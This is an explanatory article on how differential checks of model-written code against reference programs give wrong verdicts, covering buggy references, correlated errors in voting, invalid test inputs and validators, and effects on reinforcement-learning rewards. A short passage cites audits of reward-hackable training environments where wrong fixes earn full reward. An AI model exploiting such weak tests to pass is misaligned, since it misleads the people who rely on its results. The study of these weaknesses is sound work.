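# How comparing generated code with a reference program goes wrong

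## What a differential check assumes

A differential check tests a program, called the candidate, by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted program, called the reference, whose outputs are treated as correct. The code that generates the inputs, runs both programs on them and compares the results is called the harness. Developers of large language models use differential checks to judge model-written code in quantities too large to review by hand. They use the results both to grade models and to train them, so a wrong verdict can affect a published score or the model itself.

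A differential check uses a reference program because correct answers are hard to get. A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program would give for it. Inputs are easy to make up, but writing the output requires knowing the answer, which language models often get wrong. *Nexus* (2025) reports a small case study in which GPT-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model, wrote complete tests for seven benchmarks and the researchers traced each faulty test by hand to its cause. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, 88.89% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the share with wrong outputs was 79.71%. GPT-4.1-nano was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes, but inputs would presumably still be easier to write than outputs.

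A reference program can produce an expected output in one execution. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) have a model write small generator programs, some that draw random inputs from the allowed ranges and some that target the weak spots of slow or careless solutions. Another model-written program removes malformed inputs. Up to eight human-written solutions then run on the remaining inputs, and if two of them agree on more than 90% of these, their shared outputs become the expected ones. The resulting dataset covers 26,600 contest problems, most of which have official tests that are not public. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta (2026) sampled 15 inputs from each of ten model-written generators per problem and kept those on which human solutions agreed. This added 430,215 correctness tests to an existing collection. Harnesses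 of this kind usually run the reference once and store its outputs. The check follows the same logic as running the reference each time, except that the single run permanently sets the expected outputs.

### Five assumptions behind a verdict

Write c for the candidate, r for the reference and ≈ for the comparator, the rule that decides whether two outputs count as the same. The harness samples some inputs, and the candidate passes when

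c(x) ≈ r(x) for every sampled x.

That line leaves out the task. Let S be the specification, a relation that holds between an input x and an output y when y is an acceptable answer to x. S has a domain D, the set of inputs for which an answer is required. A candidate c is correct when S(x, c(x)) holds for every x in D. People rarely have S in a form that a computer could evaluate, so they use the reference as a substitute.

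For the substitute to work, "c(x) ≈ r(x)" and "S(x, c(x))" have to be true or false together on every input that the harness runs. Take one such x. It had better lie in D, since outside D nothing that c returns can count against it. Suppose also that x has one right answer, a(x), so that S accepts an output exactly when it is the same as a(x), in whatever sense of "same" the task intends. If r is right on x, then r(x) is the same as a(x) too, and c(x) is acceptable exactly when it is the same as r(x). If ≈ coincides with the task's notion of sameness, the harness is testing precisely that. The argument also treats r(x) as a single value, which it is only if r returns the same thing each time it runs. So the verdict rests on five assumptions:

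1. The reference is right: S(x, r(x)) holds for every x in D.
2. Every sampled x lies in D.
3. The reference is repeatable: it gives the same output for the same x on every run.
4. Each x in D has one right answer, up to differences that the task ignores.
5. The comparator ≈ holds between two outputs exactly when the task counts them as the same.

Repeatability follows from the other assumptions, because a reference that is right on every run, for an input with one right answer, must give the same answer each time. It is listed separately as a reminder to run the reference twice, since people tend to check it by running it once. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives a shorter list, in which passing a reference assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour. "Incidental behaviour" there has to cover both which of several right answers a program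 gives and how it writes that answer, and these need different fixes.

If all five assumptions hold, the check gives the right verdict on every input the harness runs. The verdict can also be right when an assumption fails. For example, a task may have a dozen right answers, and a candidate still passes if it happens to choose the same one as the reference. This is common when both programs use the same standard library call, and it can hide a broken check for a long time.

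### One small task that can break all five

One example is the task "return the k most frequent words with each word's share of the text". Jon Bentley set Donald Knuth a version without the shares for a magazine column, and *A Literate Program* (Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy, 1986) contains Knuth's solution and Doug McIlroy's review of it. Knuth complained that the problem "still isn't well defined", because several words might be equally frequent or the text might hold fewer than k words. He chose to list tied words alphabetically and stop after k words. McIlroy answered with a pipeline of six Unix commands that sorts by count and leaves the order of tied words to the sort utility.

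A year later David Hanson read the same sentence differently. He took k to count frequencies instead of words, and tried his program on Bentley's own statement of the problem, in which "the" occurs three times and "and", "file", "in" and "k" occur twice each. For k = 2, Hanson's program prints all five words, while Knuth's rule gives only "the" and "and". Van Wyk remarked in *Literate Programming*, the column that published Hanson's program, that Hanson had solved a slightly different problem from Knuth. A harness that used either program as its reference would have marked the other wrong.

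Bentley's statement is 29 words long and contains 23 different words, so it is a convenient test input. This section uses the following specification. The text contains at least one word, and k is at least 1. The answer lists k different words in order of decreasing frequency, or all of them if there are fewer than k. Any choice among tied words is fine. A word's share is its count divided by the number of words in the text, and the task doesn't specify how many digits to write. The table covers the assumptions one by one.

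| Assumption | What breaks it | What the harness then does |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is right on D | k is larger than the vocabulary: for k = 30 the reference steps through 30 entries of a 23-entry list and crashes | Fails a candidate that correctly returns all 23 words |
| Every input lies in D | The text is empty, so that any share would be 0/0; the reference returns an empty list and the candidate raises an error | Fails the candidate over an input that the task never covered |
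| The reference is repeatable | The reference collects the words in a Python set before sorting by count, and Python changes the order of a set of strings between runs | Expects "the, and" after one run and "the, file" after another |
| Each input has one right answer | For k = 2, four words tie for second place | Accepts one of four right answers and fails the other three |
| The comparator matches the task | The share of "the" is 3/29, or 0.10344… | With exact comparison, fails a candidate that returns 0.1034; with rounding to two decimals, passes a candidate that counts 30 words, since 3/30 also gives 0.10 |

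The candidate that counts 30 words has an ordinary bug. It splits the text at anything that isn't a letter, so the full stop at the end leaves an empty string, which it counts as a word. In a three-word text, the same bug turns a share of 1/3 into 1/4, and rounding to two decimals would no longer hide it.

The example is contrived, in that few tasks violate every assumption at once, but tasks that violate one are common. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports that roughly a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large programming-contest site, have several right answers. In the dataset that He and colleagues built, plain string comparison is the default, but 25.4% of the problems needed a special function to decide whether two outputs were equivalent.

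### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A check can reject a correct candidate, which is a false rejection, or accept a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. In software testing, a procedure that tells right behaviour from wrong is called a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. An oracle that makes false acceptances is therefore unsound, and one that makes false rejections is incomplete.

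Some broken assumptions cause only false rejections. This happens when inputs fall outside D, when a task has several right answers, when the comparator is too strict, or when the reference's output varies between runs but is always right. The check accepts a wrong output on an input the harness ran only if the reference is also wrong on that input or the comparator is too loose. A wrong reference can cause either error, since the check then rejects correct candidates and accepts those that share the reference's mistake.

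False rejections are the easier error to look for, because one can run a positive control, a program known to be correct, through the whole harness and see whether it passes. The reference is a poor positive control for itself. Running r against its own stored outputs will expose a reference that varies between runs, and sometimes a comparator that cannot recognise equal values, but it will miss every other fault in the table. A second correct solution, written by someone who made different choices about ties, is a much better control.

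A wrong candidate can also pass because the harness tried too few inputs and missed the ones on which the candidate fails. This is a different problem, because the check was right about every input it ran. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) is the standard demonstration. Liu and colleagues raised HumanEval's average from 9.6 tests per task to 764.1 by generating more inputs and treating a reference solution's outputs as correct. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

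One example from Liu and colleagues is a ChatGPT function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts them correctly, but its last line converts the result to a set and back, which discards the order. The original tests happened not to show this, but the function returned 8, 1, 6 when given two copies of the list 6, 8, 1.

More inputs fix that kind of failure, but they don't fix a false assumption. They often make the problem worse, because a generator that produces hundreds of texts will eventually produce an empty one and many with ties. Liu and colleagues ran into this and wrote explicit conditions on the permitted inputs for 83 of the 164 tasks, so that invalid inputs wouldn't cause spurious mismatches. A harness that generates a thousand inputs needs such written conditions, whereas a person picking ten by hand can leave out the invalid ones by judgment.

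### From compiler testing to rewards

Software testers needed a source of right answers, or "test oracle", long before language models. Barr and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978. Davis and Weyuker soon described a substitute called a pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program that a different team writes independently or in another language, and whose output should match that of the first. They intended it for programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", where no list of right answers exists.

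The name "differential testing" comes from *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), which describes testing C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. "The ugliest problem in testing is evaluating the result of a test," McKeeman wrote, and his remedy was to use computer time instead of human effort. His system generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, and kept the cases where the results differed. Very few tests would produce differences if the software was usable, so it was feasible to run millions of them.

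McKeeman knew that two compilers may disagree and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. Whenever his system found a difference, it regenerated the test with a check around each arithmetic operation. It discarded the test if the program had broken the rules of C, for instance by shifting a number by more bits than it has, which is undefined behaviour (the standard imposes no requirement on the result). His tests also printed only a few significant digits of each floating-point number, so that rounding differences would be ignored. These precautions concern the domain and the comparator. Most of the bugs that turned up were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own, but this did little harm because none of the compilers was treated as a reference. A difference was only a candidate for a bug report, and a person looked at the shortened test before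 anyone acted on it.

Reinforcement learning removes that person. The model writes several programs, or rollouts, for the same task, and the harness runs them all. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard reward as 1 if the program's output equals the stored output on every test and 0 otherwise, using a test suite that is "assumed ideal". The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for its group and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring programs more likely. Chambon and colleagues call reinforcement learning for code correctness "now established". *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the code as the primary reward wherever there is an oracle that takes little effort to use, both for translating between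 programming languages and for writing new programs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) says that training of this sort "treats a pass as ground truth". The paper uses "false positive" for wrong code that the tests accept. McKeeman used it for a difference between two correct results, which is nearly the opposite error, so the term is best avoided. The paper also points out that these acceptances do not behave like random noise, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every rollout. A false rejection can be just as persistent if the harness's stored output breaks a tie differently from the program. While building their dataset, Chambon and colleagues could still ask whether an unexpected failure came from an invalid test, a wrong label on the human solution, or a problem unsuited to automatic testing. Once training begins, the failure gets a reward of 0 whichever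 of these is true.

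## Reference programs that contain bugs

When a reference has a bug, the harness rejects correct candidates on the affected inputs and accepts candidates that share the bug. Liu and colleagues found such a bug while extending HumanEval's tests. One task asks for a function that decides whether a date is valid, and a line of the original reference returned False if `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python applies "and" before "or", so this condition holds for any day above 30, whatever the month, and the reference called 31 December 1999 invalid. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would have fixed the line.

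None of HumanEval's own inputs exposed the mistake, so it did no harm until someone added more inputs. Ten random dates from one year have about an 18% chance of including a 31st, and 200 have a 98% chance. Adding inputs to a test with a wrong reference therefore makes it nearly certain that every correct candidate fails.

A false acceptance requires more of a coincidence, because the candidate has to match the reference on every input the harness runs, including those where the reference is wrong. But models sometimes repeat a benchmark's mistakes. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, describe a HumanEval task whose description gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15, when it is actually 8, halfway between 6 and 10. When they asked ChatGPT in December 2023, it also answered 15, which they take as a sign that the model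 had seen the benchmark in training. That mistake was in the task's text, but a wrong reference program can get into training data just as easily.

### How often references are wrong

In 2023, Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference programs and compared the old ones with the new ones. They found defects in 18 of the 164 references, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were only slow, so about 9% of the references could return a wrong answer. That is a lot for short functions handwritten for a benchmark. Benchmarks for generating database queries also contain wrong reference queries.

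The errors in HumanEval also spread to datasets derived from it. Koohestani and colleagues report that versions in other programming languages copied the errors, and that versions with extra tests used the incorrect reference programs to generate expected outputs. The second finding doesn't apply to the dataset that Liu and colleagues describe, because they replaced the reference programs before generating the outputs.

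Koohestani and colleagues then made a corrected version of HumanEval, called HumanEvalNext, on which the scores of ten open models were on average 31.22% lower than on the original. The new version also has harder tasks and better test coverage, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of wrong references. Correcting a reference would, if anything, raise the score of a model whose answer was already right.

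Few benchmark makers seem to check their data. In *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined 274 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and found that nearly 70% had no quality assurance for their data. The makers of 22.6% checked some of the data by hand, and only six benchmarks (2.2%) were checked by running the code. Cao and colleagues found incorrect reference code even in highly cited benchmarks, and over 18% of the 274 had supplied data to later ones. The figures on checking don't show what share of reference programs are wrong.

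Newer audits cover the datasets that developers use to train coding agents, systems that let a language model edit and run code over many steps. A task in these datasets usually has a description of a problem in a software project, a reference fix and some tests. The harness runs the tests on the agent's code and never compares that code directly with the reference fix. According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a task qualifies for a dataset if its tests fail on the unrepaired code and succeed after the developers' fix goes in. The fix and the tests must therefore agree, but they would also agree if both reflected the same misunderstanding of the problem.

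*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports an audit of 17,861 such tasks. On 5,351 of them, a plausible wrong fix earned the full reward, and on 1,233 the tests required behaviour that isn't in the description. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 2.3% of a sample of rewarded rollouts in one NVIDIA dataset were wrong fixes. Both audits found failures of the tests. The second confirms its findings with new tests that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails, which assumes the reference is correct, so it is unlikely to catch a bad one. The HumanEval count is old and comes from easy tasks, but it is still the most direct measurement of bugs in reference programs.

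### Running programs that are known to be correct

The obvious way to catch a wrong reference is to run a positive control and check any input on which the two disagree. Liu and colleagues did this with one new program per task, and found the missing brackets by looking into a disagreement over 31 December.

Controls are easy to find for programming contest problems, because each problem comes with many submissions that the contest site accepted. Chambon and colleagues started from a collection of about 12,275 contest problems. They cite an earlier finding that the tests for more than 4,000 of these reject nearly all correct submissions. When almost every control fails, something in the harness is broken, but the failures alone don't show what.

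However, these controls may contain bugs even though they are called "known to be correct". In *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite a count of 3,440 bugs in human-written programs that contest sites had accepted. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The accepted program only checks whether they add up to 17, so it outputs yes for 5, 4 and 8. A control like this might pass if the reference has the same bug, or fail if the reference is correct.

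### Voting among several references

If no single program is reliable, a harness can run several and take the majority output as the expected one. Say that three references are each wrong on 10% of inputs and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

So the majority vote cuts the error from 10% to 2.8%. That figure is exact for a yes-or-no task. It is a worst case for tasks with more than two possible outputs, because two wrong references may give different answers, and the harness can then discard the input because no answer has a majority.

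This all assumes that the references make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 2% of inputs are hard in a way that makes every reference give the same wrong answer. Each reference is still wrong on 10% of all inputs, and its remaining mistakes are independent of the others'. The table compares the two cases.

| Number of references | Wrong majority, independent mistakes | Wrong majority, 2% of inputs fool everyone |
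|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |

Adding more references pushes the error of the vote towards zero if their mistakes are independent. But if all the references are wrong on the same 2% of inputs, the error never drops below 2%, because the vote on those inputs is unanimous and wrong. How much voting helps therefore depends on how often programmers who work separately make the same mistake.

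In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, which they called the gold program.

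Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Not all of the 1,255 joint failures would have changed the result of a vote, because Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the wrong outputs differed.

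About half of the faults involved two or more programs. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, some students checked whether the angle at one of them was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Other programmers could easily make the same mistakes.

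Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program in safety-critical systems and taking the majority output, a method called N-version programming. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper limits its conclusions to the single application tested and says that voting may still help, though less than the independence calculation predicts.

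The paper also describes an argument for testing two versions of a program against each other and assuming that the output is correct whenever they agree. Some recent datasets get their expected outputs in a similar way. Chambon and colleagues at first kept a set of 15 generated inputs if at least two of up to ten human solutions gave identical outputs on all 15. They later had to add stricter filters.

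### When a new test contradicts the labels

Chambon and colleagues ran their new tests on solutions already labeled "correct" for a sample of 257 problems. The average pass rate of these solutions fell from 99.99% on the original tests to 89.98% with the new tests added. The share of wrong solutions that passed also fell, from 8.27% to 2.11%, so the new tests were catching real errors. These figures don't show whether the newly failing "correct" solutions also contained errors.

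Chambon and colleagues inspected some of the problems by hand and found that the answer varied between them. The last column gives the pass rate for solutions labelled "correct", all of which had passed the original tests.

| Problem | What the inspection found | Pass rate with the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Three solutions had real bugs | 98.28% |
| 20 | The new tests were valid and exposed real bugs | 92.67% |
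| 97 | A generated input broke the task's rules | 48.00% |
| 67 | The inputs were too large for most solutions to finish in time | 11.76% |

More than 7% of the "correct" solutions to Problem 20 were wrong, and the original tests could not detect the errors. If the harness had used one of these solutions as its reference, it would have stored the wrong output as the expected output, and a correct candidate would have failed.

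The share of "correct" solutions that fail a new test doesn't reliably show whether the solutions or the test are wrong. In the four problems in the table, the solutions were wrong when only a few failed and the test was wrong when many failed, but other problems may not follow this pattern. Suppose the task is to list the k most frequent words in a text, and 100 solutions are labeled "correct". A new test asks for 30 words from a text with only 23 different ones, and 30 of the solutions crash. If the task statement limits k to the number of different words, the test is invalid and the 30 solutions are fine. If there is no such limit, the test is valid and all 30 have a bug. The failure rate is 30% in both cases, so no threshold can distinguish them, and someone has to read the task.

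A better clue is which solutions fail together, and on which tests. Chambon and colleagues reason that when several different tests reject the same group of similar solutions, the group probably lacks something that the task requires. When one isolated test rejects many of the controls, the test is more likely to be too slow, invalid or ambiguous. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a large group that fails together may share a bug, or the test may fall outside the task's limits. But grouping the failures reduces the reading, because a person can look at one solution from each group and one input on which their results differ.

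Chambon and colleagues used thresholds instead of building such a procedure, and dropped a problem if more than 25% of its "correct" solutions failed the filtered tests. They acknowledged that a stricter limit would have favoured easy problems, where the original tests were already good enough, and removed the hard ones where better tests matter most. Problem 77 stayed in, although 19.48% of its "correct" solutions failed. Inspection suggested that it was a hard problem with many subtleties that the original tests had missed. In total, generating and filtering the correctness tests removed 867 of 3,928 problems.

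### References written by a model

Most tasks don't come with hundreds of human solutions, but models can write the reference programs instead. They can produce enough of them to take a vote on the correct output, though the vote is still reliable only if the programs don't make the same mistakes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They had 23 models in five agent systems each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, while independent failures would have given about 115. Switching languages made little difference. Shape of Code reports 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust ones, compared with 6, 57 and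 6 expected if failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues tried voting with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. That is a useful gain, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs at these failure rates.

The failures were also concentrated in a minority of the groups. In the test, 11,844 groups never failed, so given the average, the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each. That is worse than the average single program, and close to the 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed together. It seems that a group either avoided one common mistake entirely or contained it at least twice, so that the wrong answer won the vote.

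Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had said that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity in the specification. Whether or not ambiguity causes the errors, adding more models that interpret the specification the same way won't fix the reference program.

Because programs can share mistakes, TrickCatcher, a tool by Liu, Chen and colleagues, does not assume that the majority output is correct. It tests a program that has passed all its existing tests but may still have a bug. A model reads the task and the program, and writes several repaired variants. TrickCatcher discards any variant that fails the existing tests, and runs the rest on new inputs from a generator written by a model. If any variants disagree with the original program on an input, TrickCatcher takes the most common output among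 those variants as the expected one.

The sum-to-17 program shows why this can work. Suppose three variants pass the four existing tests. One correctly checks for 5, 5 and 7, another still checks whether the sum is 17, and the third checks whether it is at most 17. On the input 5, 4, 8, only the correct variant outputs "no". A majority vote would wrongly choose "yes", while TrickCatcher ignores the variants that agree with the original program and chooses "no".

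TrickCatcher's weakness is that it assumes the program under test is wrong whenever anything disagrees with it. If the program is right and one variant has a new bug, that variant sets the expected output. A developer who checks each report may tolerate this, but a harness that graded candidates by the same rule would reject correct ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 366 human-written and 151 AI-generated programs with known bugs. They report F1 scores of 41% to 51% on their three sets of programs, compared with 25% to 36% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of bugs found. Stronger models would presumably write better variants, though the experiment by Ron and colleagues suggests that they would still share some mistakes.

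### Disagreement without any reference

Another option is to compare a model's answers with each other instead of with a reference program. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) sample several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. They define incoherence as the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on a random input.

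Incoherence sets a minimum on the error rate. If a task has one right answer for each input, two programs that disagree can't both be right. The probability of a disagreement is therefore no greater than the probability that the first program is wrong plus the probability that the second is, which gives

incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

For example, if pairs of samples disagree 20% of the time, the average sample must be wrong at least 10% of the time. But low disagreement doesn't mean the samples are correct, because a model that makes the same mistake in every sample has an incoherence of zero.

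Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models, using ten programs per task and about a thousand inputs. Among the tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and on 66% in HumanEval. With GPT-4o, detection on MBPP rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. More random sampling also helped, since it makes the programs more varied.

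Even on the MBPP tasks where all the samples agreed, the average error was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. Valentin and colleagues measured error against the benchmark's own references, so bugs in those references may account for some of the 19%, though probably not most of it.

Disagreement is therefore more useful for judging models than for judging individual programs. Ranking the 16 models by the number of tasks without disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them against the references, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. But a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, so it can't replace the reference in a check that must accept or reject each candidate. Valentin and colleagues also say that their method never raises a false alarm, but this is true only if each input has one right answer. If two correct programs listed tied words in different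 orders, the method would count the difference as evidence of an error.

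## Invalid inputs and cases the task leaves open

Even a reference without bugs can cause wrong verdicts if the harness runs it on inputs for which the task requires no particular output. Some of these inputs are invalid because the task excludes them, as the word-counting task excludes an empty text. Others are valid, but the description doesn't specify what to return. The reference usually returns something either way, and the harness then treats that output as the required answer, even though it only reflects how the reference happened to be written.

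One way to tell an excluded input from an open case is to ask whether a correct program may crash on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that an excluded input has no right output, so a program may do anything on it. On a valid input, the user can expect an answer even if the task allows many, so an unplanned crash is a bug.

### An empty list, a cycle and an unnamed error

Whether an empty list is a valid input depends on the task. Its sum is 0 by convention, and sorting it gives an empty list, so a candidate that crashes on an empty list in either task is wrong. But an empty list has no largest element. Suppose a task asks for the largest of a list of positive numbers, and the reference starts from 0 and updates that value whenever it finds a larger number. The reference returns 0 for the empty list, while a candidate that uses Python's built-in `max` raises an error. Both programs are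 fine, because the task has no answer for an empty list, but the harness would fail the candidate.

Topological sorting orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forwards, for example to list each job after the ones it depends on. No such order exists if the graph contains a cycle. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph with a cycle as its example of an invalid test. Two standard algorithms can give different outputs on such a graph. Suppose it has edges from A to B, B to C, and C back to B. One algorithm repeatedly removes and outputs a node that has no incoming edges. It outputs A and stops, because B and C each still have an incoming edge from the other. The other algorithm explores the graph depth-first and puts each node at the front of the list once it has explored everything beyond it. If it starts at A and ignores nodes it has already visited,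 it outputs A, B, C.

Both algorithms are correct on every graph without cycles, but a harness that used either as its reference would fail the other on this graph, which has a cycle. Checking the order directly wouldn't help, since the checker would reject both outputs. If the task said to print −1 when there is no valid order, this graph would be a valid input with one right answer, and both programs would be wrong.

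Errors can also be part of the required behaviour. If a task requires an error when a withdrawal exceeds the balance, an overdraft is a valid input, and a candidate that returns a number is wrong. But if the task doesn't specify the type of error, a harness that checks for the reference's `ValueError` will wrongly fail a candidate that defines its own error type. If the description doesn't cover overdrafts at all, it is unclear whether they are valid inputs. Liu and colleagues list unstated input domains and unstated error handling among the common flaws of benchmark descriptions.

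### Generator and validator programs

Tests for programming contest problems can contain invalid inputs, even though the problem descriptions usually specify the permitted inputs precisely. The official tests are mostly private, and most of the tests in CodeContests, a public training set of 13,610 problems, come from mutation, which means making random changes to existing inputs. Mutation can easily break a problem's rules. For example, changing one edge can create a cycle in a graph that must not have one.

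Asking a model for the inputs isn't reliable either. When Liu, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write inputs directly from the stated rules, 40.1% were invalid. They got better results when the model wrote a program to generate the inputs. On HumanEval's short tasks, invalid inputs from these programs caused no false alarms.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Peking University, also use generator programs, but have a second program check the inputs. A model reads the problem, lists the constraints, suggests mistakes that contestants might make, and writes a generator with about 20 commands for running it. In one example, the problem is about a garden with at most 200 squares, up to seven of which contain buildings. The generator takes the garden's dimensions, the number of buildings and a layout, such as "corners" or "block".

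Another model call produces the validator, a program that reads an input and reports any constraint the input violates. If an input fails, the model that wrote the generator receives the report and revises the generator until all the inputs pass.

The validator may be wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues test it on the sample inputs from the problem description. Those inputs are all valid, so this test can only show that a validator is too strict. The researchers acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find a constraint the validator overlooks.

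One validator published as a demonstration appears to accept some invalid inputs. It is for a map-colouring problem in which the countries are polygons that must not overlap. The validator checks whether a corner of one polygon is strictly inside another and whether any borders cross. Two identical squares overlap completely, but every corner of one lies on the border of the other and no borders cross, so the validator would accept them.

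Later systems also test validators on invalid inputs. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes three validators, ten valid inputs and 30 invalid ones that a small change would make valid. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model searches for invalid inputs that a validator accepts and unusual valid inputs that it rejects, then repairs the validator. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. Some constraints are hard to check, such as a guarantee that a graph has a path visiting every node exactly once.

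In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues run their generated tests on known correct and incorrect solutions and use the failures to revise the tests. If correct solutions fail on an input that breaks an overlooked constraint, the failure could expose that constraint.

### How many contest tests were invalid

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement with improved validators on 2,000 problems and got 71.4%, so the original figure seems about right. On the same problems, 99.7% of the CodeContests+ tests were valid.

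A small share of invalid tests can make many problems unreliable, because a candidate usually has to pass every test. If 1% of tests were invalid and spread randomly, a problem with 100 tests would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. In practice, invalid tests probably cluster in problems with complicated constraints, so they affect fewer problems but make those close to useless.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the effect on verdicts using real contest submissions already labeled correct or incorrect. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each, which gave 1.72 million submissions. Running them all took more than 300 million program executions. For each problem, they calculated the share of correct submissions that the tests accepted and the share of incorrect ones they rejected.

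On over 4,000 problems, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, a finding that Chambon and colleagues cite. The high rejection rate for incorrect submissions isn't evidence of good tests, since a harness that failed every submission would reject 100% of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct submissions to invalid inputs and to missing checkers on problems with several right answers, but don't say how many problems each cause accounts for.

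They then counted the problems on which both shares were at least 90%. CodeContests+ had almost twice as many of these problems as CodeContests when it used about 98 new tests per problem, and over 80% more when it used only 25, about a quarter as many tests as CodeContests.

Zhou and colleagues ran a separate comparison on 7,538 problems, with 13 correct and 13 incorrect submissions for each. The table shows their false rejection rates beside the validity rates from Shi and colleagues. A model wrote the inputs in the TACO dataset directly, whereas He and colleagues built the HardTests dataset with generator programs.

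| Dataset | Valid tests, according to Shi and colleagues | Correct submissions rejected, according to Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 46.3% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 25.8% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 31.6% |

Zhou and colleagues say that invalid inputs often cause the false rejections. That is plausible for CodeContests, but CodeContests+ has hardly any invalid tests and still rejected nearly a third of the correct submissions. Its false rejections must have another cause, perhaps faulty checkers or differences in compilers and time limits. Shi and colleagues copied the compiler setup of Codeforces, removed the remaining invalid tests and repaired the checkers, then found that the CodeContests+ tests rejected only about 4% of correct submissions.

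With invalid inputs removed, the CodeContests tests also did much better in that setup, accepting 98.96% of correct submissions on the 1,000 problems that need only an ordinary comparison of outputs. The two studies used different problems and submissions, so the improvement isn't all due to removing invalid inputs, but the result is still good evidence that the remaining tests were mostly usable.

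### The gain in reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, once with the CodeContests tests and once with their own. A program earned a reward of +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise. They evaluated both versions on LiveCodeBench, averaging over 15 answers per problem.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Solved after training with CodeContests | Solved after training with CodeContests+ | Gain in percentage points |
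|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

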